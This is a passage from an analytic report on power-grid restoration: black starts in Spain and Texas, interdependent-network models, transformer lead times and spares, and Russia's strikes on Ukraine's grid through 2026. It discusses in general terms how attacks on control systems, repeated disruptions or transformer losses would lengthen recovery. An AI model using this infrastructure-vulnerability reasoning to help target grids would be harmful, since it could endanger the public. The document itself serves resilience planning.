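A substation can have power long before the homes around it do. At about 23:00, about 70% of Spain's transmission substations had power but only 51% of demand was back, because operators also needed enough generation to supply each substation's customers. A utility can therefore report progress while many customers are still without power. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported at about 17:00 that supply had returned to areas of ten regions, but about half of the country's demand was still unserved more than five hours later.

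Conditions in Iberia were about as good as a national blackout allows. The equipment was intact, the weather was mild, both neighbours could help and nobody was trying to stop the work. ENTSO-E's panel still found enough problems to make recommendations on black-start capability, testing and communication (briefing slides for *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2026). Restarts under worse conditions would probably take longer, and some might fail several times before succeeding.

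### How a restart can fail

Black-start units, which are meant to start without power from the grid, may fail to do so. They are usually idle or doing other work, so a fault can go unnoticed for years. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some black-start units failed to start, according to the panel's final account. The trade publication Digital Substation says the lessons include mandatory tests every three years, or after significant changes to a plant's voltage regulation or protection.

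Having several units helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If three units each have an independent 10% chance of failing, all three fail in one case out of a thousand. If they share a fuel pipeline that has a 10% chance of running dry, all three fail in at least one case out of ten.

A dead grid may also have no live neighbouring grid to draw power from. French power reached Spain eleven minutes after the collapse, but an island nation without an undersea cable has no such help, and neither does a country in a continent-wide blackout. Operators then have to rely entirely on plants that can start without outside power, and build each live section of the grid outward from one of them.

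Control systems can fail too. Operators normally open and close switches from a control room, often hundreds of kilometres away. During the Iberian restart, several distribution companies couldn't operate some of their substations remotely, even after power had returned, and had to send crews by road. La Moncloa found no sign of a cyberattack in any of the organisations it examined, so these were ordinary faults. An attacker who deliberately damaged the control systems might force crews to visit far more sites. Operators might also not know whether their screens showed the true state of the grid, so they would have good reason to check each step before taking the next.

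An attacker who is still present can interrupt the restart itself. Suppose a restart needs N hours without interruption, disruptions come at random once every M hours on average, and each disruption sends the work back to the beginning. The average time to finish is then

M × (e^(N/M) − 1) hours.

If a restart needs 16 hours, a disruption every 48 hours on average raises the total to only about 19 hours. A disruption every 16 hours raises it to about 27 hours, and one every 4 hours raises it to about 214 hours, or nearly nine days. The total grows much faster than the frequency of disruptions because the operators rarely get 16 hours without one.

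This calculation is too pessimistic for a real grid, since a disruption seldom destroys all the progress. When Spain's southern island went down, the Basque and Catalan ones kept running. If the 16-hour restart consists of four 4-hour stages, and a disruption costs only the stage in progress, then even with a disruption every 4 hours the average total falls from 214 hours to about 27. Building several islands therefore limits the progress lost to each disruption, as well as letting crews work in parallel. The calculation also assumes that disruptions break nothing. If they destroy equipment, crews have to repair or replace it before they can try again, and the supply of parts matters more than the limits on the black start.

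### Texas in February 2021

The Texas grid came within minutes of needing a black start during the cold spell of February 2021. The grid, run by ERCOT, covers most of the state and has only small links to the rest of the continent. In the early hours of 15 February, so many power plants had failed that the frequency, normally 60 hertz, fell below 59.4 hertz and stayed there for a little over four minutes. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, more power plants would have disconnected automatically to protect themselves, which would probably have brought down the whole grid. The operators stopped the fall in time by deliberately cutting power to customers.

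If the grid had collapsed during the storm, Texas would have depended on 28 black-start units to restart it. All 28 used natural gas as their primary fuel, according to a Reuters account in OK Energy Today's *FERC and others say Texas relies too much on natural gas* (2023). They were therefore exposed to the same frozen gas equipment as many of the plants that had already failed. An official inquiry later found that some black-start units had been unavailable during the storm, according to FERC, the federal energy regulator.

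Nobody knows how long a restart would have taken, because operators never had to attempt one. It might have worked even without some of the units, since one unit can be enough to start an island and a plan normally includes alternatives. But the units' failures were linked to the same emergency that would have made them necessary, so their performance in mild weather would have been a poor guide to how they would perform that night.

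The inquiry led to FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023). (NERC is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for grids in the United States and much of Canada.) Nine electricity and gas companies took part voluntarily. Utility Dive reported that the study advised planners to check each unit's fuel arrangements, look for single points of failure, and give priority to the gas equipment that supplies black-start units and the *next-start* units that follow them. FERC also wanted grid operators to include other fuels where feasible, but none of this is binding. A companion study, NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), covers the two larger grids that supply most of the rest of the country.

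### Interdependence

Texas also shows why it can be hard to restart one system at a time when two systems are *interdependent*, meaning each needs the other to work. Gas-fired plants need a steady flow of gas, while many gas wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors need electricity. When operators cut off customers in February 2021, they also cut power to some of the gas equipment that supplied the power plants, which reduced the supply of electricity further. FERC concluded that the gas and electricity industries have to plan a restart together.

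Other systems also depend on the grid, and the grid depends on some of them. Water utilities need electricity to run their pumps, and many power plants need water for steam or cooling. Hospitals and telephone exchanges have diesel generators, but filling stations and fuel depots need electricity to load the trucks that refill them. Those trucks, and crews travelling to substations, also need clear roads. Most sites keep some reserve, so any one of these shortages may be tolerable for a few hours, but not once the reserves run out.

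Grid operators need telecommunications to coordinate every step of a restart. Suppose a restart takes 16 hours with working telephones and data links, but the batteries at telecom sites last only 8 hours. Operators finish half the work before the batteries run out. If they then work half as fast, because crews have to drive back for instructions or wait for a radio channel, the remaining 8 hours of work take 16 hours, and the whole restart takes 24. If they work only a quarter as fast, the restart takes 40 hours.

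In general, if the batteries last B hours, the restart needs N hours (with N larger than B), and work without telecoms proceeds at a fraction s of the normal speed, the total is

T = B + (N − B) / s.

A second shortage can lengthen the delay. Suppose a restart would take 16 hours at full speed, but telecoms fail after 8 hours and halve the speed, and fuel for the crews' vehicles runs short after 20 hours and halves it again. By hour 20, operators have done 14 hours' worth of work (8 in the first 8 hours and 6 in the next 12). The last 2 hours' worth takes 8 hours at quarter speed, so the restart takes 28 hours in total. If operators could make no progress without telecoms, the restart would stop at hour 8 until somebody brought generators or new batteries to the telecom sites.

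The example is more severe than a well-planned restart would be, because operators can reconnect important telecom sites early, though they may not reach all of them in time. In Spain, an eight-hour battery would have run out at about 20:33 on 28 April, forty minutes after the main islands had joined and about two hours before half of demand was back. La Moncloa reported communication trouble between control centres and field crews, and in some cases between the national control centre and those of the distribution companies. This trouble delayed the recovery, though the companies eventually resolved it. According to the news aggregator Particle News, experts want at least 24 hours of resilient communications. In the example, 24-hour batteries would remove the delay.

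Interdependence alone therefore usually lengthens a recovery rather than preventing it. Most of the loops can be broken. A gas compressor can run on gas instead of electricity, a hydroelectric plant needs no fuel deliveries, and a truck can bring diesel from a region that still has power. A loop becomes much more dangerous if the outage leaves no such region, or if reserves run out before anyone can reach the critical sites.

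### A model of coupled networks

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, showed mathematically that two networks that depend on each other can collapse much more suddenly than one network alone. In their model, each network is a set of *nodes* (such as substations or telecom sites) linked at random. A node works only if it belongs to its network's main connected piece, and nodes in smaller fragments count as failed.

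Take a single network in which each node has k links on average. An attack or accident removes some nodes at random and leaves a share p of them. Let P be the share of all the original nodes that still work afterwards. A node works if it survived the attack, which has probability p, and if at least one of its links leads to the main piece. In a large random network, the chance that none of them does is e^(−kP), so

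P = p × (1 − e^(−kP)).

This equation has a solution above zero only if p is greater than 1/k. With four links per node, the threshold is 25%, so the main piece shrinks gradually as the network loses nodes and disappears once three-quarters of them are gone.

Now suppose that every node in this network depends on one node in a second, similar network, and the other way round. A substation needs its telecom site, for instance, and the telecom site needs the substation. When the attack removes a substation, its telecom site fails, which may cut other telecom sites off from the main piece of their own network. Those sites' substations fail in turn, and the failures go back and forth until no more nodes drop out. A pair of nodes now works only if both belong to the main pieces of their networks, so the term in brackets appears twice:

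P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))².

This equation has a solution above zero only if p is greater than about 2.455/k. With four links per node, the threshold is about 61%. The coupled networks therefore collapse once an attack removes about 39% of the nodes from just one of them, while a single network can lose 75% before it collapses. Solving the two equations for a few values of p shows how abrupt the change is.

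| Nodes removed | Nodes still working, single network | Nodes still working, coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

The coupled networks lose all service once 40% of their nodes are gone, though a planner would see the decline at 30% and even 38% as bad but manageable.

This model's numbers can't be used as forecasts because real grids differ from it. Utilities build lines between nearby places, not at random. Few substations stop the moment their telecom link fails, and most telecom sites have batteries, so dependence is neither complete nor immediate. Later work by some of the same physicists found that the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline again when a small enough share of nodes depend on the other network. The model also leaves out repair and time, so it can't predict how long recovery takes.

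Failures also spread differently in the model than in a real grid. In the model, a node fails when it loses its connection to the rest. In the Iberian blackout, generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, although the lines to them were intact. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) compared the simple kind of model with others that represented the physics of power flow. In all but the most extreme of the physical models, closer coupling between the grid and its communications made the grid less vulnerable, because better information helped operators stop a cascade. Coupling was harmful when a communication failure immediately caused a failure in the grid.

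That result limits what one can infer from Buldyrev and colleagues' mathematics, but doesn't refute it. Two systems that depend on each other can have a threshold beyond which both fail. Whether a particular grid has one, and where it lies, depends on how long each part can work without the others. Engineers can extend that time with batteries, stored fuel and manual controls.

### Testing the plans

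Operators can't black out a country to test how quickly they could restart it, so they rely on tests of individual units and on exercises. NERC holds GridEx, the largest grid security exercise in North America, every two years. The eighth took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a tabletop discussion the next day. More than 370 organisations took part, according to the American Public Power Association.

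SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page* describes the scenario as a coordinated cyber and physical attack by a hostile state. The organisers wanted to stress crisis response and recovery plans. They also planned to involve gas companies, telecom companies and the governments of the United States and Canada, according to *2025 Grid Exercise VIII* (2025), a briefing by PJM, a large regional grid operator. This makes the exercise relevant to interdependence, because a utility that practises alone can assume that its gas and telephones will work.

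NERC published recommendations and observations from the exercise in March 2026. GridEx did not measure restoration time, because the attacks were simulated and nobody had to start a cold turbine or reconnect a city whose heaters had been off all night. Participants in this kind of exercise can discover that two companies' plans rely on the same fuel supplier, or that a control room has the wrong telephone number for a gas operator. But the exercise doesn't test whether a particular black-start unit will run steadily when it has to supply an island alone, which several Spanish plants failed to do.

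## Why can the loss of large transformers take years to repair?

A black start can restore power to a substation, but the power goes no further if the transformer there has burnt out. Replacing a large power transformer can take longer than almost any other grid repair, because factories build each one to order and many customers are already waiting.

### What a large power transformer does

A transformer changes the voltage of an alternating current. Power plants generate electricity at 5 to 34.5 kilovolts (kV), and the transmission grid carries it at 115 to 765 kV, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014). Higher voltages waste less energy. In the simplest case, a line that delivers power P at voltage V carries a current of P/V, which heats the line at a rate of

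(P/V)² × R,

where R is the line's resistance. Raising the voltage from 20 kV to 400 kV therefore cuts the loss by a factor of 400. Other transformers lower the voltage again near the customers.

A transformer has two copper windings around a steel core. Current in one winding magnetises the core in one direction and then the other, and the changing magnetic field produces a voltage in the second winding. The voltages have the same ratio as the numbers of turns, so a unit with 100 turns on one side and 2,000 on the other turns 20 kV into 400 kV. The core and windings sit in a tank, usually full of oil that cools and insulates them. Insulated terminals called *bushings* connect the windings to the lines outside.

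A transformer counts as large if it can carry at least 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or roughly 100 MW. Nobody has published a full count of large transformers in the United States. Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* cites a federal estimate of about 2,000 at the highest voltages, 345 kV and above, and possibly tens of thousands in total.

### Why factories build each one to order

Manufacturers make on average only about 1.3 large transformers for each design, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. *What if America Went Completely Dark?* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the journalist Christopher Cox, who calls these machines "the industrial equivalent of a Fabergé egg". The buyer specifies the two voltages and the power rating, and the designer then weighs the cost of copper and steel against the energy the transformer will waste over its life. It must also be small and light enough to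 reach the site.

A spare with the right voltages and rating may still be a poor match. Substations often run two transformers side by side, and the load divides between them according to their *impedance*, a measure of how strongly each opposes the current. Suppose two 250 MVA units share a load of 500 MVA. With equal impedances, each carries 250 MVA. If a replacement has an impedance of 8% and the older unit has 12%, the replacement carries 300 MVA and overheats, while the older one carries 200 MVA. Operators could still use the pair by limiting the total load to about 417 MVA. They would probably accept that limit in an emergency, but the number of transformers in storage can overstate the number of suitable spares.

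### What limits production and delivery

A transformer's core is made of thin sheets of *electrical steel*, a grade that is easy to magnetise and wastes little energy. A unit rated at 300 to 500 MVA needs about 77 to 100 tonnes of it. In 2013 only two American companies and eleven major foreign ones produced it, and only some of them could make the high-permeability grade generally used in large cores. Bushings can also cause delays, since manufacturers usually customise them and may take up to five months to supply them.

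The shortage of skilled workers is another constraint. Workers stack the core, wind the copper coils and fit the two together, and much of this is handwork that takes years to learn. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) reports that manufacturers described the lack of workers as one of the largest obstacles to expansion. The report is from the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), a group of senior executives that advises the US president. Robots could do more of the work if many orders were alike, but custom designs make automation difficult.

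Workers then dry the assembled core and windings in an oven, because moisture weakens the insulation. They have to finish the tank before the drying ends, or the windings start to absorb moisture again. Even a little dust can impair the finished unit. Testing is the last step and requires a large hall with high-voltage equipment. If a factory has one test bay and each transformer occupies it for a week, the factory can't finish more than about 50 a year, even if it winds coils faster. A unit that fails has to be repaired and tested again.

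Manufacturers have been slow to add capacity. Some expanded during the American housing boom of 2004 to 2007 and then suffered badly in the financial crisis, which made them wary when demand rose again. Several are now expanding. Siemens Energy expects to start production at a plant in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy plans to have a larger one running in Virginia by 2028, according to POWER's *Transformers in 2026*. Until then, the United States will still depend heavily on imports. NIAC estimates that domestic factories supply only about 20% of the country's large power transformers.

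Moving a finished transformer is slow because it can weigh up to 410 US tons (about 370 tonnes), while railways normally carry loads of up to about 100 US tons. The heaviest units need special railcars, and North America had only about 30 of these in 2014. On the road, the haulier needs a permit from every state along the route. Officials may also have to inspect bridges first, and after an earthquake or a war, some of those bridges might be gone. The U.S. Department of Energy describes one trailer that has 192 wheels and takes up two lanes. Workers drain the oil and remove the bushings and radiators before the journey, then put everything back at the substation.

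### Lead times since 2010

The average wait for a new transformer has grown from months to more than two years.

| Period | Time from order to delivery | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5 to 12 months from US factories, 6 to 16 months from foreign ones | U.S. Department of Energy |
| 2021 | About 50 weeks | NIAC |
| 2024 | 120 weeks on average, 80 to 210 weeks for large units | NIAC |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 128 weeks on average, 144 weeks for generator units | POWER |

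Generator units are the transformers that raise the voltage at power plants. The 2010 figures come from a trade investigation into large units and the later ones from the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie, so the series isn't perfectly consistent, but the overall rise is too large for this to explain. Reliamag gives a wait of 143 weeks for generator units in 2025 and reports that both waits had eased slightly since the previous quarter. Between 2019 and 2025, American demand grew by 119% for power transformers and 274% for generator units, as data centres, new power plants and the replacement of old equipment all drew on the same factories.

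Supply appears to be tight. Large transformers cost roughly 40% more in 2024 than in 2020 after inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers*, although more expensive materials could account for part of the increase. Patrick Tarver, who runs a brokerage called Bolt Electrical, disputes that there is a shortage. He told POWER that he could deliver a standard substation transformer within 12 to 14 months of approval of the engineering drawings, and he blames the long waits on utilities, whose lists of approved suppliers exclude alternatives. As a broker, he has an interest in saying so, and his figure leaves out the time before the drawings are approved.

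Even if the shortage is real, Tarver's figure helps to separate the time a transformer takes to build from the time an order spends waiting. In 2010 some American factories delivered within five months, so most of a 128-week lead time is probably spent waiting.

Suppose a factory finishes 50 large transformers a year, needs nine months to design, build and deliver each one, and has 100 orders it hasn't started. A new customer waits two years for a turn and then nine months for the work, or 33 months. If the factory moves an emergency order to the front, that customer waits only nine months, and everyone else waits about one week longer. Forty emergency orders would delay every other customer by almost ten months.

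### How long a large loss might take to replace

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for a disaster. Suppose (all the numbers are invented) that a country loses 60 large transformers. Its utilities have 20 spares that fit, and manufacturers agree to divert 4 units a month that they were building for other customers. The country closes the gap in

(60 − 20) / 4 = 10 months.

If the 40 replacements had to join the back of the queue instead, the first would arrive after 128 weeks, or nearly two and a half years. The ten-month estimate leaves out transport and installation, but crews can work on several sites at once, so these might add weeks or a few months.

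Recovery time rises quickly with the number of transformers lost, because the stock of spares doesn't grow with the damage. The shortfall takes 25 months to close if 120 units are lost and 45 months if 200 are lost. By the definitions given at the start, a loss of 60 would be recoverable harm and a loss of 200 would be slow-recovery harm, even though each transformer is equally difficult to build in both cases.

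The diversion rate matters as much as the number lost. Four units a month is nearly the entire output of the factory in the earlier example, and not all of that output would fit the damaged substations. Governments can order domestic factories to put emergency work first, but a country that imports most of its transformers needs foreign factories and their customers to agree. They probably would if only one country were in trouble. After damage on several continents, every country would compete for the same deliveries.

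Some transformers that look lost may be repairable. All 17 transformers disabled in the Metcalf shooting were back in service within a month. A bullet hole that drains the oil can disable a transformer without ruining its windings, but a transformer usually has to be replaced after a fire inside its tank.

### Spares, reserves and mobile units

Utilities can share spare transformers so that none has to prepare for the worst case alone. Since 2006, members of an American scheme run by the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, have agreed to keep a set number of spares and sell them to a member that needs them. The obligation applies only after a terrorist attack that leads the president to declare an emergency. Members wouldn't have to sell their spares after an earthquake, though they could still choose to help. Another scheme, Grid Assurance, buys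 transformers itself, stores them in warehouses and releases them to utilities that pay a subscription.

The federal government has mostly left transformer reserves to the industry. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says federal agencies help ensure adequate reserves through advice, coordination and research. NIAC recommended that the government also act as a "buyer of last resort". It would buy transformers whenever orders fell and factories ran below a set level of capacity, store them, and release them when lead times became too long. This would protect manufacturers from the slumps that made them afraid to expand.

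Under the proposal, the government would start buying transformers only in a slump, but factories currently have more orders than they can fill. The reserve might therefore stay empty for years, just when a large loss would take longest to replace. Buying before a slump would fill the reserve sooner but make other buyers wait longer.

Standard designs would make any reserve more useful. Suppose a region has ten types of transformer and can't predict which type will fail. Two spares of each type would require 20 units, and the region would still be short if three of one type failed together. If two flexible designs could replace all ten types, a stock of 10 units might offer similar protection. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026) describes American work on flexible and modular transformers, including nine projects selected in December 2024 to share more than $20 million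 of federal money. It also lists a matrix showing which existing units can replace one another. The matrix costs far less than a new transformer, and utilities could use it straight after an attack.

Engineers can also make a replacement easier to move by using three single-phase units in place of one large three-phase transformer. Each unit is much lighter. In a 2012 trial supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, crews took three such units by road from Missouri to Texas and had them running in less than a week. The units already existed and the roads were clear, so the trial tested only transport and installation, not manufacture. Utilities also keep smaller transformers permanently mounted on trailers. These can supply a town while the main unit is away for repair, but they are too small to replace the largest transformers on the transmission grid.

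### What utilities expect

Weinmann, Cotilla-Sanchez and Brekken (2022), in *Toward Models of Impact and Recovery of the US Western Grid*, asked utility experts in the Pacific Northwest how long they would need to restore or replace badly damaged equipment after a great earthquake. On the lognormal curve they fitted to the answers, 60% of the destroyed high-voltage transformers are working again by about day 430, or 14 months.

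The experts assumed, as instructed, that crews were available and could reach every site. They also assumed ordinary lead times, without the rush of orders that a real disaster would cause. Weinmann and his colleagues therefore treat the results as a best case, although the survey left out emergency supplies and federal help, which could speed up the work. Average lead times have also lengthened since the survey. With a lead time of 128 weeks, a newly ordered transformer would arrive around day 900.

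The researchers then simulated a magnitude 9 earthquake 2,500 times on a synthetic model of the western American grid. In the median run, about 15% of the load in the damaged region lost its connection, and repairs took 171 days to bring the region back to 99% of its normal connected load. By then, about 93% of the disconnected load had been reconnected. In the slowest 5% of runs, reaching the 99% level took at least 237 days.

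Service returned much sooner than the typical high-voltage transformer was back in operation, because a substation can reconnect its customers once one working path exists, even if other equipment there is still broken. But Weinmann and colleagues counted load as restored once it was connected, even if there might not be enough power to supply it. When they separately calculated whether the grid could carry the load, they often found no stable solution until nearly three months or more after the earthquake. This could mean that the grid would be unworkable, but the researchers lean towards the explanation that the software handles badly damaged networks poorly.

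### Running a grid with fewer transformers

A country short of transformers may still have electricity. Suppose a region needs 10,000 MW in the early evening and 6,000 MW at night, and its surviving transformers can carry 7,000 MW. Everyone has power at night, but in the evening operators have to cut 3,000 MW, which they can do by disconnecting districts in turn. If they share the cuts equally, each household loses power for about 30% of the peak hours, while hospitals and waterworks can stay connected.

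Operators could reduce the cuts further by asking factories to work at night and by running power plants close to customers. They could also load the surviving transformers beyond their normal limits. This heats the insulation, which by a common rule of thumb ages about twice as fast for every 6°C rise in temperature. A few hours of overload may be acceptable, but months of it could destroy more transformers. The grid would also have lost the spare capacity that the N-1 criterion requires, so an ordinary fault could cause another blackout.

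These conditions could cause hardship for a long time, especially for industries that need a constant power supply, but they are still very different from a blackout that lasts until the last transformer arrives.

### The claim about nine substations

In March 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an unpublished study by FERC had found that losing nine of the country's about 55,000 substations on a hot summer day could black out the United States from coast to coast. The newspaper also quoted an internal memo, which said that the whole grid would be down for at least 18 months if attackers destroyed nine key substations and a transformer manufacturer. Later accounts often omit the manufacturer and present the 18 months as a finding of the study.

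The study used a power-flow model, which calculates how electricity divides among the lines and transformers of a network for a given pattern of supply and demand. The analyst removes some substations, finds which remaining components are overloaded, removes those too, and repeats the calculation until the network settles or collapses. This can indicate whether a cascade is possible, but not how long recovery would take, because the model doesn't include repair crews, spare parts or factories.

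The 18-month figure must therefore have come from somewhere else. It is close to the wait for a new transformer when demand was high, which the U.S. Department of Energy put at 18 to 24 months in 2014. The memo's estimate may rest on the assumption that power would return only when new transformers arrived. But the other substations would still be standing after the cascade, and operators could begin restarting them within hours.

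If each of the nine substations had six large transformers and all of them were destroyed, the country would lose 54, slightly fewer than in the earlier example. With the same spares and diversions, it would replace them in eight and a half months. Some regions might have rotating outages for most of that time. The whole country would stay dark only if the rest of the grid could not run even at reduced capacity without those nine sites, which seems very unlikely.

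A cascade across the whole country is also less likely than the claim suggests. The mainland United States has three separate grids, in the east, the west and Texas, and the direct-current links between them don't transmit drops in frequency. One cascade can't black out all three, so attackers would have to cause three collapses at about the same time. Cascades also tend to stop before they reach the edge of a grid. The August 2003 cascade, for example, left most of the eastern grid running.

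David Ortiz, an Energy Department official briefed on the study, told the *Wall Street Journal* that grids are designed to be resilient and that attackers would find it difficult to disable many sites. Because FERC never published the study, outsiders cannot check how it treated automatic disconnection of customers or the operators' response, either of which could stop a cascade. The secrecy is understandable, since the full study would be a guide for attackers. But the claim deserves less confidence than its frequent repetition suggests, because it has never undergone ordinary scientific criticism.

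In 2014 FERC approved a standard that requires owners of transmission substations to identify any whose loss could cause widespread instability or a cascade, and to prepare plans to protect them.

A more pessimistic argument doesn't depend on transformers. In a passage from Cox's article that Fitzgerald reproduces, a restart becomes less likely as fuel runs out, because many utilities need fossil fuels for their black-start units. This is a danger if the first attempts fail and no neighbouring region has power, but one region restarted from hydroelectric plants could begin to supply the others.

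Now that lead times are longer, the memo's estimate of 18 months looks less extreme for replacing individual transformers, but it still looks as extreme for restoring power to a whole country. A national shortage lasting several years would probably require the loss of hundreds of transformers, a breakdown in trade with the countries that make them, or repeated attacks on the replacements.

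## What does Ukraine show about repeated deliberate destruction?

Since October 2022, Russia has been attacking Ukraine's power system, including the equipment that Ukraine installs to replace earlier losses. This is the closest case to a sustained attempt to destroy a whole country's grid. Russia had carried out 5,796 strikes by February 2026, according to a study by the research group Green Deal Ukraina, reported in UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. At the worst points Ukraine had less than a third of its pre-war generating capacity, yet the grid kept running.

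### The phases of the campaign

Russia's first coordinated strike, on 10 October 2022, used 84 cruise missiles and 24 drones. By late morning it had damaged 11 important energy sites in eight regions and Kyiv, according to UNN's *Four Years of Energy Warfare* (2026). Russia hit some power plants that winter but concentrated on the high-voltage network, especially the substations that connect power plants to cities. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Ukraine's Energy Security and the Coming Winter* that missiles and drones damaged about half of Ukraine's large substations in 2022 and 2023.

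In spring 2024 Russia shifted its attacks to the power plants themselves. Ukraine lost 9 GW of capacity between March and May, mostly at thermal and hydroelectric plants. In late August, an attack with more than 200 missiles and drones cut power to about 8 million households.

Gas and heating became major targets in 2025. Early that year, strikes cut Ukraine's gas production by 40%, according to the IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025). The industry had fully recovered by the end of the summer, but attacks on 3 and 4 October then shut down almost 60% of production. By autumn 2026, Naftogaz, the state gas company, had counted over 400 attacks on its sites that year, about twice as many as in 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حرب الطاقة... شتاء صعب يداهم روسيا وأوكرانيا ويفاقم متاعبهما* (2026). In October 2026, a representative of the grid operator, Ukrenergo, told the news agency AFP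 that Russia had also begun to strike high-voltage lines directly.

The IEA's capacity figures show the effect on electricity supply. They mainly cover *dispatchable* capacity, meaning plants whose output operators can raise when they need more power.

| Date | Available capacity | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invasion | About 38 GW | |
| After the first year | About 19 GW | Occupation, destruction and damage |
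| Mid-2024 | About 12 GW | Strikes on power plants |
| Before winter 2024/25 | About 15 GW | Repairs |
| October 2025 | 17.6 GW (official forecast) | Repairs and new capacity |
| Mid-January 2026 | About 11 GW | New strikes |

The last figure comes from the IEA's *Energy System Resilience* and may not cover exactly the same plants as the others. The losses also include about 6 GW at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces captured rather than destroyed.

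Ukraine gained 5.6 GW of generating capacity in about 16 months before October 2025, then lost 6.6 GW in just over three months. At the earlier pace, making up that loss would take about 19 months. The actual recovery seems to have been faster, since Ukraine exported about six times as much electricity as it imported in September 2026, according to UNN. But demand is low in September, which makes the recovery look stronger than it was. Some of the capacity missing in January may also have been in working plants that were cut off from the grid.

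### How Ukraine restores supply

When there isn't enough electricity, Ukrenergo disconnects groups of customers in turn on hourly schedules. In mid-January 2026, demand was 18 GW and the grid was about 7 GW short. If all customers had shared that gap equally, each would have lost power for about nine hours a day. Some areas, including parts of Kyiv, were without power for 17 hours a day or more, probably in part because strikes had also damaged local networks. Even so, the system as a whole did not collapse that winter (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026, *Lessons from last winter*).

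Imports cover part of the shortage. On the day the invasion began, Ukraine had just disconnected, for a planned test, from the grid it shared with Russia and Belarus. In March 2022 engineers synchronised Ukraine's grid with the continental European one, a job they had expected to take months. Ukraine imported a record 4,436 GWh in 2024, but the guaranteed import limit in winter is 2.1 GW, only about 12% of an 18 GW peak. The imported power also arrives in the west, and damage to the network can keep it from reaching areas near the front line in the east, where shortages are often worst.

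Crews draw replacement parts from stockpiles and foreign donations. Donated transformers are particularly valuable because a new one can take more than two years to arrive. In 2024, workers were dismantling a thermal power plant in Lithuania to be reassembled in Ukraine, according to the American broadcaster KVIA. The IEA recommends standardizing designs and signing agreements that give emergency orders priority at the factory.

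Ukraine also tries to make each strike do less damage. Barriers and concrete shelters can protect a transformer from fragments and some drones, though they are expensive, slow to build and much less useful against a direct missile hit. The IEA considers air defence by far the most important protection.

Small generators spread capacity across more sites, so an attacker would have to hit many more places to remove the same amount. The government has encouraged gas turbines of 5 to 40 MW, and it would take 225 of the largest to match the 9 GW lost in spring 2024. Some small generators can also keep a hospital or waterworks running when the surrounding grid is down. In September 2025 DTEK, the country's largest private energy company, opened a group of batteries that can supply 600,000 homes for two hours. Batteries only store electricity, but they can cover an evening peak or give operators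 time to start another plant.

These smaller sources can't yet replace large plants. Olena Pavlenko, who runs the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group, told AFP that the smaller sources would not meet Kyiv's needs (Mediafax, *Ucraina se grăbește să-și asigure aprovizionarea cu energie înainte de venirea iernii*, 2026).

All of this depends on crews with years of practice, who know which repairs to make first and how to build a temporary route around a damaged substation. But people interviewed for the Green Deal Ukraina study estimated a staff shortage of 25–30% at critical infrastructure sites.

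### Odesa in November 2026

In November 2026, Russian strikes badly damaged the main grid around Odesa, a large Black Sea port, and the situation worsened after a big attack on 20 November. Trolleybuses stopped, water and heating failed in places, and schools prepared to teach online for a week, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks cause 'serious damage' to Odesa power grid*.

Ukrenergo said it was physically impossible to deliver enough electricity to Odessa, even if enough generating capacity was available, because the strikes had damaged the equipment that carried power to the city (UA.News' *Odessa continues to experience severe power outages following Russian attacks*). Auckland had the same problem in 1998.

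Crews worked through 21 November and into the night, but air-raid alerts repeatedly forced them to stop. If a repair needs 48 hours of work and alerts stop crews for eight hours a day, the repair takes 72 hours.

Some critical facilities had power again on the morning of 22 November. A day later, about three days after the large attack, Ukrenergo said it had restored power to the city's critical infrastructure, and the water supply was gradually returning, according to UA.News' *Power has been restored to critical infrastructure facilities in the Odesa region* (2026). Engineers were still working on backup routes for other customers. The energy ministry had not said how many people were without power, so nobody can calculate a 90% recovery time from the public reports.

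Reconnecting customers then caused new failures. Local outages in the region rose 15-fold as people switched on heaters and other powerful appliances at once, according to DTEK's statement in UA.News' *In the Odesa region, the number of power grid failures increased 15-fold* (2026). This surge in demand, called cold load pickup, also makes black starts difficult. DTEK asked customers to unplug appliances during an outage and turn them back on one at a time. On 28 November another strike hit a DTEK site and cut off more than 6,000 customers, according to UA.News' *Russia attacked a DTEK energy facility in the Odesa region* (2026).

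### Damage that outlasts the blackouts

Power can return to a city within days while the system that supplies it stays damaged for years. Temporary routes and rationing get electricity to customers, but destroyed power plants still have to be rebuilt.

Russia destroyed the Trypillya thermal power plant near Kyiv in spring 2024. Ukraine rebuilt it, but 19 drones severely damaged it again in September 2025. After another attack on 9 November 2026, the plant stopped producing any electricity or heat, according to UA.News' *Transformers Are Exploding in the Kyiv Region Due to Grid Overload*.

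The recovery formula from the start of the report gives very different results for equipment and service. Taking the 12 GW of mid-2024 as the low point, Ukraine had regained about 22% of its lost capacity by October 2025:

(17.6 − 12) / (38 − 12) ≈ 0.22.

Customers were much better off than this suggests. The IEA reports that households had 1,951 hours of outages in 2025, so they had power for about 78% of the year. That is still poor service, and saying that each blackout was repaired within days leaves out how often another followed.

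Individual blackouts in Ukraine are recoverable harm. The damage to its generating system is slow-recovery harm, because rebuilding will take years.

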